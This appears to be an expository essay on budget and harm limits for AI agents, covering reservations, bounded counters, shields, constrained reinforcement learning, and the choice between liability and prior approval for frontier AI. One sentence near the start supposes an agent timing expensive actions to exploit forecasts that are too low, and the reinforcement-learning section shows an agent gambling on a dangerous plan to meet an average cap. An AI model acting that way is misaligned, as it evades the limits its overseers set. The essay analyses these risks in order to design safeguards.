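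For a dataset with *n* records, this can require replacing ln(1/δ<sub>g</sub>) under the square root with about ln(ln(*n*)/δ<sub>g</sub>). Ignoring constant factors, the square-root term for a million records then grows by about 25 percent if the failure probability is 1 percent, but by only 6 percent if it is one in a billion.

Forecasts of an agent's spending have a similar weakness. If each forecast has a 1 percent chance of being too low and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 forecasts is too low is 63 percent. An agent that could recognise when a forecast was too low could wait until then to take an expensive action.

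Recent work shows that these results depend on how the charges add up. According to *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026), letting the analyst choose charges along the way adds no privacy loss under the strictest form of differential privacy, where δ is zero, or under several common variants. But *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) considers a more detailed standard that describes the loss with a whole curve. Under that standard, the obvious filter, which combines the curves and stops at a threshold, does not always keep the loss within the limit.

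Dollars add up exactly, so a spend cap can be checked by summing the cost of each action. A cap on harm may not work this way, because two pieces of information can each be harmless but reveal a secret together. A budget that counted the harm of each piece separately would miss this.

### Several servers sharing one limit

A single record of the remaining budget is easy to reason about, but every server has to contact it before acting, which slows down large groups of agents. A server that loses its connection has to stop. O'Neil's escrow method lets a database reserve amounts for many users at once. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) adapts this method to work without a central record.

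Their *bounded counter* divides the remaining amount among the servers in advance. Each server can use its own share without asking the others, and it can transfer part of that share to another server. Suppose three servers have a joint budget of $30:

| Event | A's share | B's share | C's share | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| A spends $5, B $4 and C $2 | $5 | $6 | $8 | $11 |
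| C transfers $2 to A | $7 | $6 | $6 | $11 |
| A loses its connection and spends $7 | $0 | $6 | $6 | $18 |
| B and C spend the rest | $0 | $0 | $0 | $30 |

The shares and the spending always add up to $30. The limit holds without anyone knowing the overall total, and A can keep working while disconnected.

Out-of-date information doesn't cause the servers to exceed the limit either. Only A can reduce A's share, by spending or transferring money, so A's record includes every reduction. The record may not yet include a transfer from C, but then its figure for A's share is too low, which is safe. The servers record transfers as running totals, such as "C has sent A $2 so far", so receiving the same message twice doesn't change the total.

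The drawback is that a server can have too little money for a call even when enough remains in total. After the first round of spending, $19 remains, but no server can make a $9 call until another one transfers money to it. To reduce such delays, a server that is running low requests half the difference between its share and that of a server with more. If a server goes offline, the others can't use its share until it returns or someone establishes that it has failed for good.

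Balegas and colleagues tested the method in three Amazon data centres, two in the US and one in Europe. They set a counter to 6,000 and had clients use it up. With ordinary counters, whose copies update one another after a delay, the clients used more than 6,000, and the excess grew with the number of clients. Clients using the bounded counters did not exceed the limit.

A single strictly synchronised record also stayed within the limit, but simultaneous updates conflicted and often failed. In a separate speed test, half of all updates failed with 100 clients and 90 percent failed with 200. The better of the two bounded-counter designs added only about 2 milliseconds to an update when traffic was light.

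If servers have to keep working while disconnected, the cap must be divided among them in some way beforehand. Zhu and Wang point out that two disconnected workers could otherwise each spend the last unit, and the record might still show zero units left when they reconnect.

Workers can overspend even a correctly divided budget if the software refunds a payment whose outcome is unknown, because another worker may spend the money before the original payment goes through. Waiting longer before the refund does not help, because a slow payment and a failed one look the same until a reply arrives. Zhu and Wang allow a refund only if the receiving service confirms that it never accepted the request and will refuse it if it arrives later. Otherwise, the system keeps the money reserved or writes it off. In tests on small systems with crashes, repeated messages and lost connections, spending stayed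 within the budget. The tests also caught a deliberately faulty version that gave refunds after a timeout.

Budgets can also grow by mistake when separate branches of work merge. If two agents pass their results and remaining budgets to a third, the third can add the amounts only if they are separate money. If both refer to the same $5, adding them would create a budget of $10. The design therefore tracks where each part of a budget came from and rejects duplicates.

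### Training an agent to meet a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning gives an agent a limit during training, so that it learns to stay within it. In the standard version, the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is low enough:

$$\text{maximise } E[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[\text{total cost}] \le d .$$

During training, the software usually adjusts a penalty on each unit of cost, raising it when the average cost is above *d* and lowering it when the average is below *d*.

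However, the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose *d* is 25, and an agent's behaviour has a cost of 0 in 99 percent of runs and 2,500, or 100 times the limit, in the other 1 percent. The expected cost is exactly 25, so the behaviour is acceptable.

An average does limit how often this can happen. If costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, gives

$$P(\text{cost} \ge k d) \le \frac{1}{k} .$$

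At most 1 percent of runs can therefore cost 100 times the limit or more, and in the example exactly 1 percent do. The cost of a single run has no upper bound.

A limit on the average can lead an agent to gamble. In an earlier example about impact penalties, a safe plan earned 30 points with an impact of 5, and a dangerous plan earned 100 points with an impact of 10. If the average impact may be at most 5, the agent can flip a coin to decide between following the dangerous plan and doing nothing. This earns 50 points on average with an average impact of 5, so the agent prefers it to the safe plan. If the limit of 5 applied to every run, the agent would choose the safe plan.

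Designers can choose stricter limits. For the behaviour that costs 2,500 in 1 percent of runs, the choice matters a great deal:

| Limit | Does the behaviour meet it? |
|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | Yes, the average is 25 |
| Cost above 25 in at most 1 percent of runs | Yes, exactly 1 percent |
| Average of at most 25 over the costliest 5 percent of runs | No, that average is 500 |
| Cost of at most 25 in every run | No, some runs cost 2,500 |

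The third limit is much stricter than the first two, but it would still allow a cost of 2,500 in one run out of 2,000.

To meet the last limit, the software can track the remaining budget and remove every action that could exceed it. This applies the reservation rule inside the training environment. It works from the first training run, before the agent has learned anything.

The software has to keep removing those actions after training, because none of the training methods that Lamb and colleagues tested kept every run within budget.

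### Shields

A *shield* is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, using a model of what each action could lead to. It can catch problems that checking only the next charge would miss. Suppose an agent has $5 left and wants to rent a server. Starting the server costs $2, and saving its data and shutting it down costs up to another $4. The $2 charge fits within the budget, but it leaves the agent with $3, which may not be enough to save the data and shut the server down.

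To prevent this, the shield works out how much money the agent needs to stop safely from each situation. Let *V*(*s*) be that amount in situation *s*, let *c*(*s*, *a*) be the maximum charge for action *a*, and let *s*′ be any situation that could follow. *V* is zero wherever the agent can stop for free. Elsewhere,

$$V(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\, c(s,a) + \max_{s'} V(s') \Bigr] .$$

The minimum means that the agent can take the cheapest way out, and the maximum means that the shield assumes the worst result of each action. With *b* dollars left, the shield allows an action only if

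$$c(s,a) + \max_{s'} V(s') \le b .$$

For the server, this is $2 + $4 = $6, so the shield blocks the rental if the agent has $5 left but allows it if the agent has $6. After every action the shield allows, the agent still has enough money to stop safely, so it never gets trapped.

This guarantee holds only if the model doesn't underestimate the worst case. If closing the server could cost $7 but the model's maximum is $4, the agent can still overshoot the cap. If the model includes disasters that can't happen, the shield blocks useful actions unnecessarily.

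A designer can list every situation and result in a small gridworld, but nobody can do this for an agent that sends emails or changes shared software. A more practical option is to use a shield for the parts of a task with known costs, such as rented servers, and require a person's approval for irreversible actions in the other parts.

### Comparing the designs

The table includes a lowered charge-after limit, which can also give a worst-case guarantee. As before, *B* is the limit, *c* the largest charge, *n* the number of actions that can run at once, *r* the spending rate and *t* the reporting lag. For impact penalties, *R* is the highest possible reward and λ the penalty's weight.

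| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve before each action | Total never exceeds *B* | The enforcer controls every action and knows its maximum charge | Refuses some actions that would have fit |
| Charge afterwards, with the limit lowered to *B* − *nc* − *rt* | Total stays below *B* | *n*, *c*, *r* and *t* all have known maximums | Can leave up to *nc* + *rt* unspent |
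| Bounded counter | Total never exceeds *B*, even if servers lose contact | As for reservations, and servers don't lose their records | Money can be on the wrong server |
| Privacy filter | Loss stays within the budget, except with a small chosen probability | Each analysis stays within its declared charge | Ends the analysis when the budget runs out |
| Privacy odometer | A running bound on the loss, with the same exception, but no limit | As for the filter | A slightly looser bound, and someone else has to stop the analysis |
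| Shield | The agent can always stop within the limit | The model covers every possible outcome | Needs a detailed model and may block useful actions |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average cost stays within the limit | Training succeeds and conditions don't change | Rare runs can cost far more |
| Impact penalty | Average impact is at most *R*/λ | A perfect planner, a maximum reward and a good measure of impact | No limit on a single run |

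## When is charging afterwards the better rule?

Preventing every overshoot makes sense only if the overshoots would do more harm than the prevention. Suppose an agent has a $1,000 budget and makes about 10,000 calls, one at a time, which average 10 cents each and never cost more than $2. Charging after each call lets the agent overshoot by less than $2. Counting tokens exactly before each call, which added roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds in Khan's tests, would add 2.5 to 4.7 hours to the job. A rougher estimate is quicker but reserves several times the actual cost, so the software refuses some calls that would have fit within the budget.

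A refusal can also waste the money already spent. If the agent in the opening example needed its five-cent call to finish a report, reserving $2 for that call would block it, and the customer would have paid $9.90 for an unfinished report.

### Lowering the limit by a margin

A customer can set the limit below what they can afford and get a hard cap without estimating the cost of each call. The margin has to cover the largest possible overshoot, *nc* + *rt*, which is the cost of the calls in flight plus whatever the agent spends during the reporting lag.

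If a customer with a $1,000 budget makes ten simultaneous $2 calls and spends $3 a minute during a ten-minute lag, the margin is $20 + $30 = $50. The customer sets the limit at $950 and leaves at most about 5 percent of the budget unused.

The same margin would use up a $50 budget, so the agent could never start. Reservations work better here because they hold only what the current calls could cost. An agent with 50 cents left can still make a call that costs at most 10 cents, while a margin always has to allow for the $2 calls.

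A margin also fails if any of the four numbers is too low. If the reporting lag grew from ten minutes to an hour, the agent could spend $180 during the lag instead of $30, and the total could reach $1,150. A margin based on the average overshoot is also risky because it may be too small. In the earlier example of calls that cost one cent or a dollar, the average overshoot was about 25 cents, but an unlucky run could exceed a 25-cent margin by almost 75 cents.

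A developer can combine the two rules. The software charges afterwards until the tally reaches $950, waits for all outstanding charges to arrive, and then reserves money for each remaining call. The total still can't exceed $1,000, and the delays and refusals of checking first affect only about the last 5 percent of the budget.

### Prices and quantities

How much an overshoot matters depends on how quickly the harm grows beyond the limit. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studied a similar choice for a planner who can either charge a price for each unit of something, which works like a penalty, or fix the amount, which works like a hard cap. Both give the same result if the planner knows everything, but they differ when the planner is unsure how much it would cost people to cut back.

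Suppose a regulator expects 30 tons to be the best amount of pollution from a factory. At that level, one more ton is worth $40 to the factory and does $40 of harm. Each extra ton is worth $2 less to the factory than the one before. The regulator can tax each ton at $40 or set a quota of 30 tons. But the regulator may have misjudged the factory's needs, and every ton could be worth $20 more or $20 less than expected, with equal probability.

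Under the tax, the factory pollutes until another ton is worth only $40, which happens at 40 tons or 20 tons. Under the quota, it emits 30 tons either way. The better rule depends on how fast the harm rises:

| Extra harm from each ton, compared with the one before | Best amount | Amount under the tax | Amount under the quota | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 38 or 22 tons | 40 or 20 tons | 30 tons | Tax, by $75 on average |
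| $8 | 32 or 28 tons | 40 or 20 tons | 30 tons | Quota, by $300 on average |

Let *v* be the amount by which the value of another ton falls with each ton, *g* the amount by which its harm rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the value (here 20², or 400). In this notation, Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(v - g)}{2v^2} .$$

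The formula comes from comparing how far each rule misses the best amount of pollution. If a ton is worth *u* more than expected, pollution should rise by *u*/(*v* + *g*). The quota keeps it fixed, while the tax lets it rise by *u*/*v*, which is too much. Missing the best amount by *e* tons causes a loss of (*v* + *g*)*e*²/2. The formula is the quota's loss minus the tax's, averaged over *u*.

A price is therefore better when *g* is smaller than *v*, and a quantity is better when *g* is larger. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour either rule unless it is related to the uncertainty about value. The formula assumes that marginal value and harm change at a steady rate near the best amount. A price works badly when a little more pollution would do much more harm, as in Weitzman's example of a river that is about to become unfit for swimming. Weitzman concludes that prices can go disastrously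 wrong far more often than quantities.

For most customers, an extra dollar of spending does about a dollar of harm no matter how much they have already spent, so a small overshoot is a minor problem. But if a company also pays wages from the same account, spending the last few dollars could do far more damage, and a hard cap is safer.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI risk is harder to price than carbon emissions. A carbon tax works because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly clear, but nobody can easily measure how much one action by an AI company adds to the risk of a disaster. Weil therefore prefers liability, which makes the company pay for harm after it happens.

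### Liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares making people pay for accidents with requiring precautions in advance. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the first three into a formula. A party that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

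$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y),$$

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance that the victims sue, *h* the harm, and *y* the party's assets. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The two match only if victims always sue and the party can pay for all the harm.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of an AI developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose between three safety programmes. Applying Shavell's formula, and assuming that the developer always has to pay for harm it causes, gives these expected costs:

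| Safety programme | Price of the programme | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. The developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so it ignores the other $195 billion of harm.

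A regulator could require the comprehensive programme only if it knew enough to choose it. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows the average harm but not the harm each firm could cause. Suppose the average is $100 million, but one firm could cause $10 million of harm and another $190 million. The regulator requires both to take a $500,000 precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, because this prevents $1 million of harm on average. At the safer firm, it prevents only $100,000. A further $1.5 million precaution would prevent $1.9 million of harm at the riskier firm, but the regulator doesn't require it because it would prevent only $1 million at the average firm. Liability would lead both firms to the right choice if they could pay and victims always sued.

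Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is often best. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. But if firms can pay for very little of the harm, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to regulation.

### Liability or prior approval for frontier AI

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible approval system for frontier AI (the most advanced models). The government could require developers to get permission before they train a model, release its parameters, or offer it through an API. Before they began developing a model, developers would have to argue that it would be safe to release.

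Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, objects that regulators would have to decide which risks are acceptable while experts still disagree about how large the risks are. Courts can wait until someone has suffered harm. Weil also argues that AI companies know their systems better than regulators do, and have little reason to keep improving safety once they have approval. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that some harms emerge only when people use a system, so no advance check can anticipate them all. This is a good reason to have liability, but approval could still prevent the harms regulators can foresee.

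The main argument for approval, as the table above shows, is that a developer can't pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. Ramakrishnan adds that companies may avoid investigating risks because the records could help someone sue them. A company that already expects a ruinous judgment may also take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan wants advance regulation alongside liability. In an earlier article for Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote that they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

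Weil proposes charging developers for near misses, because some harms would be too large for them to pay for afterwards. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A court might find that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the court would award each person an extra $20 million.

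Weil acknowledges that this works only if dangerous systems usually cause a smaller accident first. If only one in ten such systems led to a court case, the extra award would have to be $20 billion to deter developers equally well. US courts also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the compensation. Legislators could change these rules.

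Weil also suggests requiring insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could get neither insurance nor enough capital to cover the risk couldn't deploy the model. This is partly a check-before rule, and an insurer would make much of the decision.

However, insurers can't cover the largest harms either. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts the limit of commercial insurance for a developer at about $20 billion, or 2 percent of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe. Using company finances from mid-2025, Trout found that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion themselves but many AI startups might not be able to. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. The race for market share may matter more, since the heads of OpenAI and xAI might act much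 the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

Current proposals combine the two approaches in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead let developers opt into safety certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse. Shavell's model suggests that certified developers would then have less reason to deal with risks the certifier had missed.

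According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025, but a separate EU law extends strict liability for defective products to software from December 2026.

The case for liability is stronger when the developer can pay for the harm and victims can trace it to the developer's model. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, liability can't replace a check beforehand, although charging damages for near misses might help. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also concludes that regulation is needed alongside liability, because liability applies only after the harm.

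### A practical test

Charging afterwards is usually the better rule if money can make up for the harm, the largest possible charge is small compared with the limit, and the responsible party can pay for the excess. If any of these conditions fails, the check should come before the action. Software can do the check by reserving the maximum charge if it has a reliable estimate of that amount, but otherwise a person has to decide.

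| Action | Can money make up for the harm? | Largest charge | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model call under a $1,000 budget | Yes | $2 | Charge afterwards, with a margin |
| The same call under a $3 budget | Yes | $2, two thirds of the budget | Reserve first |
| Renting a server with no end date | Yes | No maximum | Set an end date and reserve the cost until then |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer's records | Often not | Hard to estimate | Ask a person first |
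| Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon | No | More than the developer could pay | Require approval, and keep liability |

Dividing an action into smaller ones can help when nobody can estimate its harm well. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers could send the first 100 messages and wait a day for complaints. If the message contains a serious mistake, it reaches 1 percent of the customers instead of all of them. The wait has to be long enough for complaints to arrive before the agent sends the next batch.
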